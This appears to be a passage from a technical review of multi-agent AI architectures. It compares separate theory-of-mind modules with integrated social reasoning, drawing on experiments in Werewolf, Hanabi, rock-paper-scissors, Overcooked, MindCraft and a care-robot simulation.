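*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning about other agents from action planning more sharply. It is built for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a game in which five players talk for three rounds and then vote. The village team wins if the werewolf is among those with the most votes, so players try to avoid suspicion as well as work out who is lying.

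A language model first converts each statement into simple units, such as "player 2 accuses player 4 of being the werewolf". A small neural network with 25 million parameters then predicts a table of beliefs,

$$B[j,i] = \text{the probability that player } j \text{ gives to player } i \text{ being the werewolf}.$$

The planner looks for something to say that will make the others less suspicious of it. If the agent is player $i$, each possible statement has the reward

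$$R = -\sum_{j \neq i} B[j,i],$$

calculated as if the agent had already made the statement. A statement contains up to three units, along with a facial expression and a tone of voice, each chosen from eight emotions. That makes about 2.8 million combinations. Monte Carlo tree search tries a small fraction of them, concentrating on those that resemble earlier successes, and a language model turns the best one into ordinary speech.

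Zhang and colleagues varied the belief predictor and the search method in games against ReAct agents. Each row covers 50 games as the werewolf and 50 on the village team.

| Belief predictor | Search method | Statements tried | Seconds per search | Wins as werewolf | Wins as village | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Monte Carlo tree search | 1,000 | 18.6 | 84% | 50% | 67% |
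| Small network | Monte Carlo tree search | 500 | 7.8 | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| Small network | Monte Carlo tree search | 200 | 4.4 | 76% | 26% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Monte Carlo tree search | 200 | 634.2 | 78% | 28% | 53% |
| Small network | Breadth-first | 500 | not reported | 80% | 42% | 61% |
| Small network | Random | 500 | not reported | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Small network | Depth-first | 500 | not reported | 68% | 20% | 44% |

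With the same number of search steps, the small network did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model, in less than 1% of the time. At Gemini's speed, 500 steps would take about 26 minutes for a single statement. The small network makes 500 steps practical. Going from 200 to 500 steps raised the average win rate by 15 points, and another 500 steps added one more point.

The evidence for the particular search method is weaker. With 100 games per row, the 5-point difference between Monte Carlo and breadth-first search could easily be due to chance. 500 random tries also did slightly better than 200 guided ones, so the number of statements tried may matter more than how they are chosen.

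These ablations also never remove the belief predictor. They show that a predictor that uses less compute can replace one that uses more, and that more search makes the predictions more useful, but they don't measure what an agent gains from predicting beliefs at all. The closest evidence comes from 400 games in which Zhang and colleagues filled the seats at random from five kinds of agent. MultiMind won 49.8% of its games and the other four won between 37.8% and 42.3%, but those agents differ from MultiMind in several ways.

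MultiMind's advantage over the strongest rival was smaller in games with people. Eight volunteers each played ten games against four AI players. MultiMind won 42.2% of the time, the strongest rival 40.6% and the volunteers 40.0%.

Unlike a general language model, the small network needs training data. Zhang and colleagues generated 5,300 games in 77 hours on four graphics processors, trained the network for four and a half hours, then adjusted it with data from human games. The resulting network works only for this game. The planner accounts only for how suspicious the other players will be immediately after the agent speaks, not for how they might reply. Even when the agent is on the village team, the planner minimises suspicion of the agent, though the village wins by identifying the werewolf.

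### Do better language models still need the module?

The module's usefulness depends on the language model behind it, because the module can't do much if the model rarely produces a good hypothesis. In the original experiments, Hypothetical Minds did far better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o was the strongest of the three models Cross and colleagues tried, and GPT-3.5 succeeded against only one pattern.

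The module can also make a capable model worse. One opponent in the 2025 experiment copied the agent's last move. People spotted this easily, but Hypothetical Minds on GPT-4o won less often than chance. GPT-4o did better than chance only when it was asked for a move without any reasoning. Hypothetical Minds on Llama 3 did well against the same opponent, so the failure came from a particular combination of module and model.

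The gain can also depend on the partner. In the choice game that Mu and colleagues used, modelling the partner helped when only one of the two agents did it, but not when both did it to the same depth.

*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) directly addresses whether better models will stop needing such help. It tests language models on situations from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to infer what their partners know. A "belief graph" records what each player knows. A better model won't need the graph if it only supplies information that the language model failed to work out, but the graph might stay useful if it also lets a program search through the consequences of each action.

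On one task, models that received the graph in the prompt were right at most 20% of the time. When a program used the graph to search for good actions and limited the model to a ranked shortlist, accuracy reached 100%. In a replication with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 96.7% with the shortlist and 86.7% without it. The gain was therefore at least 80 points in the first case and 10 in the second, which fits the idea that the shortlist matters less when the model already does well. The result is also weak evidence about how models reason from beliefs, because when the program ranks the right action first, the model has little left to decide.

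None of these experiments used a current frontier model. A module helped agents using either GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but in different versions of the game, so the results don't form a trend. The benefit of splitting the calls seems the most likely to shrink, since newer models can work through several questions at length before answering. The benefit of testing predictions may last longer, because reasoning alone can't replace recording them and comparing them with later events. A small predictor like MultiMind's will remain useful as long as a planner needs hundreds of predictions and calls to a large model are slow. A proper test would run several generations of models on the same game, with and without the module, and allow the same number of tokens in both conditions.

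### Does the stated belief drive the action?

A readable belief is useful for checking an agent only if it affects what the agent does. In MultiMind, the planner uses the belief table to calculate which statement to make, so a change in the table can directly change the choice. The language model that puts the statement into words may still stray from the plan. In Hypothetical Minds, the call that chooses the next move reads both the hypothesis and the full history, so it could work out a response from the history without using the hypothesis.

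One way to test whether an agent's belief about another agent affects its action is to edit the belief and leave everything else alone. Meta's team made a similar comparison with Cicero, which had offered to stop fighting England. After a friendly reply, Cicero predicted that England would withdraw and moved its own forces away. After a hostile reply, it predicted an attack and stayed to defend. Because the team edited the message rather than the prediction, the example doesn't show that the changed prediction caused the changed orders.

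In a 2025 experiment with Hypothetical Minds, Cross and colleagues replaced the agent's module for modelling others with a correct description of the opponent's strategy and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Against two opponents whose moves depended on the result of the last round, the agent's win rate rose from near chance to over 80%. That is close to the maximum, because the opponents followed their patterns only 90% of the time. The agent could already see the history of earlier rounds, so the description must have affected its play.

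GPT-4o did nearly as well when it chose from a list of all seven strategies as when it was given the right one. So it could recognise a correct description and act on it, but had trouble coming up with one. A hint to watch how the opponent's moves depended on wins, losses and ties raised the win rates against these two opponents to 67% and 72%. Making the model's guesses more random did not help.

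The module often wrongly concluded that the opponent that copied the agent's last move would instead play whatever beat that move. After playing rock, for example, the agent would expect paper and play scissors, but the opponent would copy the rock and win. An agent that ignored its hypothesis and moved at random would win a third of the time, so a lower win rate is evidence that the false belief was driving the agent's moves.

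A correct belief about an opponent is not always enough to choose the right move, though. The hardest opponent's pattern depended on both the last result and the opponent's previous change of move, and a full description took 352 words. Even with this description, the planner couldn't reliably choose the right move.

Bhatia's *Boosting Embodied Reasoning in LLMs in Multi-agent Mixed Incentive Environments* reports a similar gap in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with the same kind of module predicted its opponent's next collection correctly 72% of the time. But in one scenario its plans took 26.5 steps on average when 13.2 would have been enough, which sometimes let the opponent start a duel before the agent was ready. A developer who looked only at the reward might mistakenly try to improve the predictions instead of the route planning.

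The Hanabi result supports the same conclusion. The models did poorly when the belief graph was only part of the prompt, even though it contained information they needed. A developer who needs a belief to affect the action can enforce the connection in code, as ESB does when a belief blocks a plan.

A more demanding test would give the planner a false belief that conflicts with the history. For example, after 20 rounds in which the opponent played scissors, an experimenter could tell Hypothetical Minds that the opponent always plays rock. If the agent then plays paper, it is following the stated belief. If it plays rock, it is relying on the history, and a developer shouldn't treat the stated belief as the reason for its moves. Cross and colleagues didn't run this test. A planner that always follows the module will repeat the module's mistakes, as happened with the copying opponent. Overruling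 the module makes the planner more robust but harder to check.

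## Arguments and evidence for integrating the two

If a planner receives too little information about other agents, a designer can change the interface to pass it more. Some researchers think the separation itself is a mistake, because an agent that deals with others needs social considerations throughout its reasoning. There is also evidence that agents can learn about their partners without a dedicated module.

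### Actions with social effects

Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014), in *From Autistic to Social Agents*, argue that people aren't rational planners with social modules attached, and that designers shouldn't build social agents that way either. In their view, every action has both practical and social effects. Small talk in a pub maintains a friendship, but it also takes time and money. A robot that approaches someone at speed arrives sooner, but may alarm them. A planner that evaluates only the practical effects of actions will misjudge its options.

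Dignum and colleagues give the example of a reviewer with a deadline. A review takes a lot of time and the penalty for lateness is small, so a reviewer who weighed only those two things would often be late. Dignum and colleagues think that reviewers usually deliver on time because they want the committee's respect. They argue that most BDI agents have only one kind of motive, to achieve goals, and they add power, affiliation and avoidance from the psychologist McClelland. They doubt that a fixed cycle through one module after another can handle these motives, because the motives influence a decision at many points.

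This counts against a planner without social goals, but a design with a separate social component can still give the planner such goals. Suppose that putting off the review saves effort worth 5 and brings a penalty of 1, so lateness looks better by 4. If the social component predicts that the reviewer would also lose respect worth 6 by being late, delivering on time is better by 2. The planner can do this sum without information about how the social component produced the 6. However, it needs such a prediction for every action it considers, and in ESB a designer would have to write behaviour rules to supply them all.

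Dignum and colleagues concede that many agent systems don't need the full range of social motives. Their paper makes a proposal but reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often a planner goes wrong by ignoring social effects.

### Social practices

A more concrete alternative is to store expectations about others together with plans, as in a social practice. A social practice is a shared, routine way of doing something, such as holding a lecture or having breakfast together. *Interactions as Social Practices* (Dignum, 2018) gives a formal account in which a practice covers who takes part and with what resources, what their actions mean, what they expect of one another and what they can do. It also contains a plan pattern, which is a partly ordered set of landmarks. Landmarks are states that the participants expect to reach, and the participants work out most of the steps between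 them themselves.

Part of an action's meaning is its purpose. Action $\alpha$ by participant $a$ has the purpose $\varphi$ in context $c$ if

$$CB\big[(\mathrm{Salient}(a,\alpha,c) \wedge \mathrm{DO}(a,\alpha)) \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Goal}(a,\varphi) \wedge B_a[\alpha(a)]\varphi)\big].$$

$CB$ stands for common belief, which means that all the participants believe a statement, believe that the others believe it, and so on. Here the statement is that if $a$ performs $\alpha$ while $c$ is the most relevant context, then $a$ has the goal $\varphi$ and believes that $\alpha$ will achieve it. For example, everyone takes a raised hand as an attempt to buy in an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom.

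The same entry therefore helps an agent choose its own action and interpret someone else's. It also spares the agent much nested reasoning, because the practice supplies the common belief that the agent would otherwise have to work out. But that belief is assumed and can be false, since a visitor who doesn't know the local routine may raise a hand for some other reason. Dignum also takes the practices as given and leaves open how an agent would learn them.

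### A care robot's morning

In *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, Cranefield and Dignum (2019) programmed part of this theory in Jason and tried it in a simulation in which a care robot has to wake a disabled man who lives alone, serve him coffee and keep him mentally stimulated.

Without a social practice, the robot has three plans for waking him and tries them in order. Talking to him doesn't work, so it shakes him, which wakes him but leaves him in a bad mood. It never tries the third plan, opening the curtains, although waking to daylight would have left him in a good mood. When they later read the newspaper together, he stops after 20 time units, whereas in a good mood he would have continued for 40.

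Cranefield and Dignum then gave the robot a "morning routine" with four landmarks:

- **Awake:** the man is awake, and the robot's expected action is to open the curtains.
- **Pills:** he has taken his pills, which he is expected to do himself.
- **Coffee:** the robot has served coffee, which it makes with a pod machine.
- **Stimulated:** he is mentally stimulated, and both of them are expected to read the newspaper.

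The man has to be awake before the pills and the coffee, which can come in either order, and both come before the newspaper.

At regular intervals, the robot runs a plan that checks whether the routine applies, for example whether the man is at home and has coffee pods. If it does, the robot suspends its own intentions to bring about these four states. For each landmark that requires it to act, it searches its existing plans for one that reaches the landmark and includes the expected action. The routine includes making coffee but not serving it, so the robot takes the serving step from its own plan. When the robot follows the routine, it opens the curtains and the man reads for longer.

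The improvement comes from what Cranefield and Dignum wrote into the routine. A programmer could have got the same result in this scenario by putting the curtains first in the list of plans for waking him. Cranefield and Dignum argue that adjusting plans one at a time won't easily coordinate several activities or adapt them to different contexts. That seems plausible for a robot with hundreds of plans, but they leave a comparison with agents that don't use social practices to future work.

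The robot also has no information about why the curtains are better. If the man had a migraine and bright light put him in a bad mood, the routine would still make the robot open them. A social component that predicted his mood could give the planner the reason as well as the recommendation. For instance, if the planner valued a unit of reading time as much as a unit of time saved in waking him, it would choose the curtains as long as daylight took less than 20 units longer than shaking to wake him.

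A more serious problem would arise if the man refused to take the pills. The robot would never reach the newspaper landmark, and it would already have suspended its own intention to keep him stimulated. It would serve the coffee and then wait until the routine no longer applied. To do better, it would have to work out why he hadn't taken the pills, which is ordinary social reasoning.

The design isn't fully integrated either. The code that handles practices selects plans as well as forming expectations, but it runs above the ordinary BDI cycle, keeps its own records and overrides the robot's other intentions.

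### Frames that change what the agent uses

Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada (2020), in *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents*, argue that sociality and cognition "should be conceived as one" because the social situation affects which knowledge and ways of reasoning a person uses. In their example, a man coaches a school football team on which his son is playing badly. He sees the boy as a liability when he thinks as a coach, but as a child who deserves a chance to play when he thinks as a father.

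They represent each role as a cognitive social frame, which has three parts. (These are neither InFFrA's interaction frames nor the frames of an interactive POMDP.) The first part is a function that filters what the agent perceives and gives it social meaning. The second is a function that scores how well the frame fits the situation. The third is a list of cognitive resources, such as beliefs, norms and planning methods, that the agent should use while the frame is in force. The agent repeats a cycle of five stages:

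1. **Perceive.** The agent collects information from its sensors.
2. **Interpret.** The frames in force turn this information into a "social context".
3. **Update.** The agent scores all its frames and puts those above a threshold in force. A frame's score rises with how well it fits and with how much the agent prefers it.
4. **Execute.** The agent runs the resources that belong to the frames now in force.
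5. **Act.** The agent carries out the resulting actions.

Rato and colleagues don't fix a formula for the score, so this example uses a simple average of fit and preference. The coach frame, with a fit of 0.9 and a preference of 0.1, scores 0.5, and the father frame, with a fit of 0.4 and a preference of 0.8, scores 0.6. Both scores exceed a threshold of 0.45, so both frames apply and the man's social context contains both views of his son. Rato and colleagues leave the conflict for the cognitive resources to resolve.

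In ESB, a designer who wanted a role to affect many plans would have to write a guard for each one, whereas a frame can switch a whole group of plans on or off. Frames could also let an agent change its reasoning strategy during a game, which ESB-RS can't do.

But this is a different interface between two parts that remain distinct. Despite the talk of conceiving the two as one, the design is fairly modular. Rato and colleagues explicitly divide their architecture into the mechanism that manages frames and the resources that deal with tasks. The resources can't read the sensors directly and have to rely on the social context, while the frame mechanism doesn't depend on how a resource works inside. A designer could replace the planning method without changing the frames.

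The filtering can also prevent a needed change of frame, because the agent interprets new information through its current frames and then uses the result to choose the next ones. If the coach frame filters out signs that the boy is upset, the father frame may never score high enough to take over. A shared store of beliefs about the boy would keep that evidence available to both frames. Rato and colleagues report no experiment, so it's unclear how often this would happen or whether frames improve an agent's behaviour.

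### Modelling minds in order to change them

In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) point out that people use their models of others to plan how to change what others think, feel and do, as well as to predict what they will do. Psychologists have mostly studied prediction. Ho and colleagues argue that planning these changes requires a causal model of the mind, which represents how perceptions, beliefs and desires produce actions.

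In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he'll go north just from having watched him on other days. To get him to go south, she has to know what would change his mind.

Suppose that Harold believes the truck is in the south car park on 40 days out of 100, and that he uses the south door and goes to that car park only on those days. Write $D$ for "Harold uses the south door" and $L$ for "Harold goes to the south car park". Then

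$$P(L \mid D) = 1, \qquad P(L \mid \mathrm{do}(D)) = 0.4.$$

The first is the probability when Grace sees him use the door. The second is the probability when she persuades him to use it every day, whatever he believes. On the other 60 days, he would go out of the south door and turn north. Using the door perfectly predicts where he goes, but persuading him to use it does not change his destination. Grace would do better to suggest that he look out of the south window, where he can see the truck.

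The same mistake could affect purchasing agent A. Suppose A phones supplier B only when an order is already in trouble. A social component trained on the records would learn that phone calls are associated with late deliveries. If the planner used that component to predict the result of a call, it might predict a late delivery, and A would stop making calls that help. A planner can therefore choose badly when it relies on an accurate prediction of B's behaviour to decide how to influence B.

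The best reply to this objection is that the planner and the causal model can still be separate components. Ho and colleagues describe one model that people use to predict, to plan and to judge others morally. If three kinds of reasoning use the same model, that's a reason to keep it in a single component that each can query. The objection still shows that accurately predicting past behaviour isn't enough to establish that the model is right about the effects of the planner's own actions.

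A more difficult problem for separation is that the plan can determine what the model needs to contain. In a second version of the example, Grace doesn't want their colleague Luke to find out about the truck. She says there are free T-shirts in the south car park, because Harold wants one and Luke doesn't. Luke's taste in T-shirts matters only because she wants to keep the truck secret from him. Ho and colleagues describe how people can build a simplified causal model to suit their plan. A separate social component could do the same only if it received the plan's purpose from the planner, so information would have to pass in both directions between them.

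Reasoning about other agents with a causal model takes effort. According to Ho and colleagues, people rely on such a model mainly in new situations, and simple predictions and habits are enough for many everyday problems. A designer could likewise have the planner query the full model only when familiar responses don't apply. Even if people do use a single model for everything, a program wouldn't necessarily have to.

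### Partner models that nobody designed

An agent might not need a social component if training alone teaches it to model its partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked by using reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The agent earned rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards it, but none for predicting its partner.

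Each partner could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each job, from 1 to 9 steps in training. The agent had an extra action that let it set its partner's job at any time, so it could deliver more soup if it knew what each partner was good at. In the tests, it also met partners with waits it hadn't encountered in training, such as 0 or 10 steps.

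Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, one had trained with a single partner, and one had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. The main agent delivered more soup than the first two, and it tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers reversed a partner's strengths halfway through an episode, the agent moved that partner to the other job and the delivery rate recovered.

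Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether the agent had a model of its partner by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the network's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. They were most accurate for the main agent and much less accurate for the agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, for which they did worse even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner.

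Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge when an agent can influence its partner. This is plausible, since knowing the partner's strengths is more useful to an agent that can act on them. But an agent that assigns the jobs can also try its partner at both, so its memory may contain more about the partner partly because it has seen more evidence.

Partner modelling also depended on the agent's own speed. The main agent had to wait 2 steps between actions. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a faster agent settled on a strategy that ignored its partner's abilities, while a slower one struggled to learn the game. They also trained five agents for each kitchen and kept only the best, so the results show that a partner model can emerge but not how reliably.

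In another experiment, the agent could perceive only its own square and what it was holding, and its partners varied in how often they acted at random. This "blind" agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal partner model, but the scores alone are weaker evidence than the probes. The agent might have learned to fetch ingredients whenever none arrived, without estimating how competent its partner was.

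The study is good evidence that an agent can learn useful facts about a partner without a dedicated module. It doesn't compare the agent with one that has such a module, so it doesn't show which would play better. It also doesn't undermine the main reasons for separation, which are that a designer can limit, check and replace the social reasoning. The probes show that the network's memory contains information about the partner, but not that this information sits in a distinct part of the network. Training a probe also requires partners whose speeds are already known. A probe doesn't let the designer correct a mistaken belief either, because that would require finding out how to change the memory and checking that the agent's choices changed with it.

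### When theory-of-mind features didn't help

Another way to test a separate social component is to train it on questions about other people's beliefs, pass what it learned to a model that does the main task, and see whether the second model improves. Researchers have tried this with *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), a set of recorded games played by pairs of people in a Minecraft world. The players had to make a particular material together. Each had part of the recipe and a tool that the other lacked, and they could talk by text chat. Every 75 seconds, the players answered questions about what they thought their partner had made, knew how to make or was making, or the same questions about themselves.

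*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) turned this into a prediction task. The full recipe is a graph with materials as nodes $V$ and the links between them as edges $E$. Player $i$ starts with only some of the links, $E_i$, and player $j$ with $E_j$. From $i$'s point of view, a model has to predict two sets:

$$\bar E_i = E \setminus E_i \quad \text{(what } i \text{ is missing)}, \qquad \bar E_j = E \setminus E_j \quad \text{(what } j \text{ is missing)}.$$

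An agent that knows what information its partner lacks can offer it without being asked. In the 2023 experiments, predictions improved with some theory-of-mind features, which are the internal signals of models trained on the game's questions. But using all of the features gave nearly the same result as using none.

In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues reran that model and built a new one that represents the recipe as a graph. They limited the new model to links that could occur in a *MindCraft* recipe, excluding, for example, links that would give a material too many ingredients. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of missing links the model finds. The ranges cover the seven possible combinations of the three kinds of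 theory-of-mind feature.

| Model | Own missing links, without features | Own missing links, with features | Partner's missing links, without features | Partner's missing links, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model, rerun | 27.7 | 26.1–28.4 | 65.4 | 66.3–67.2 |
| Graph model, unrestricted links | 23.7 | 24.7–27.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Graph model, possible links only | 57.6 | 57.1–58.5 | 56.2 | 55.5–56.6 |

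Ruling out impossible links raised the score for a player's own missing links by about 34 points, while adding theory-of-mind features to that model raised it by at most 0.9. Bortoletto and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the features in their own model or in the rerun of the older one. The better handling of recipes therefore can't have made the benefit disappear, since the older model showed none in the rerun either. The new model was also worse than the old one at predicting the partner's missing links, which Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to a difference in training.

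They then checked whether the theory-of-mind features contained information about the players' beliefs. A simple classifier predicting the players' answers about what had been made scored 60.6 with these features, 51.6 and 49.5 with signals from models trained only to find missing links, and 46.7 with random noise, so the features did contain extra information. But the missing-link signals did about as well as the features on questions about what players knew, and better on questions about what players were making. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the features may mostly reflect patterns in the data unrelated to mental states, or that the missing-link models may have learned some theory of mind by themselves. They consider the first explanation more likely, though the second would fit the Overcooked results.

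Finally, they replaced the features with the players' actual answers. This made almost no difference to the new model, which scored 58.2 for a player's own missing links without the answers and between 58.2 and 58.6 with them. Even a module that answered these questions perfectly would therefore have helped little here, since knowing that a partner has already made a gold block does little to identify which links are missing from a recipe. By contrast, a correct description of the opponent greatly improved Hypothetical Minds in rock, paper, scissors, where the best move followed directly from it.

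The *MindCraft* results are a reason not to add a theory-of-mind module just because a task seems social, but they are weaker evidence for integration. The models predicted links from recordings and did not choose actions, so the study doesn't test what a planner would gain from the same information. The data come from about 160 games, which may be too few to detect a small benefit. Predicting what a partner doesn't know is also social reasoning, so even the models without the extra features did some of it.
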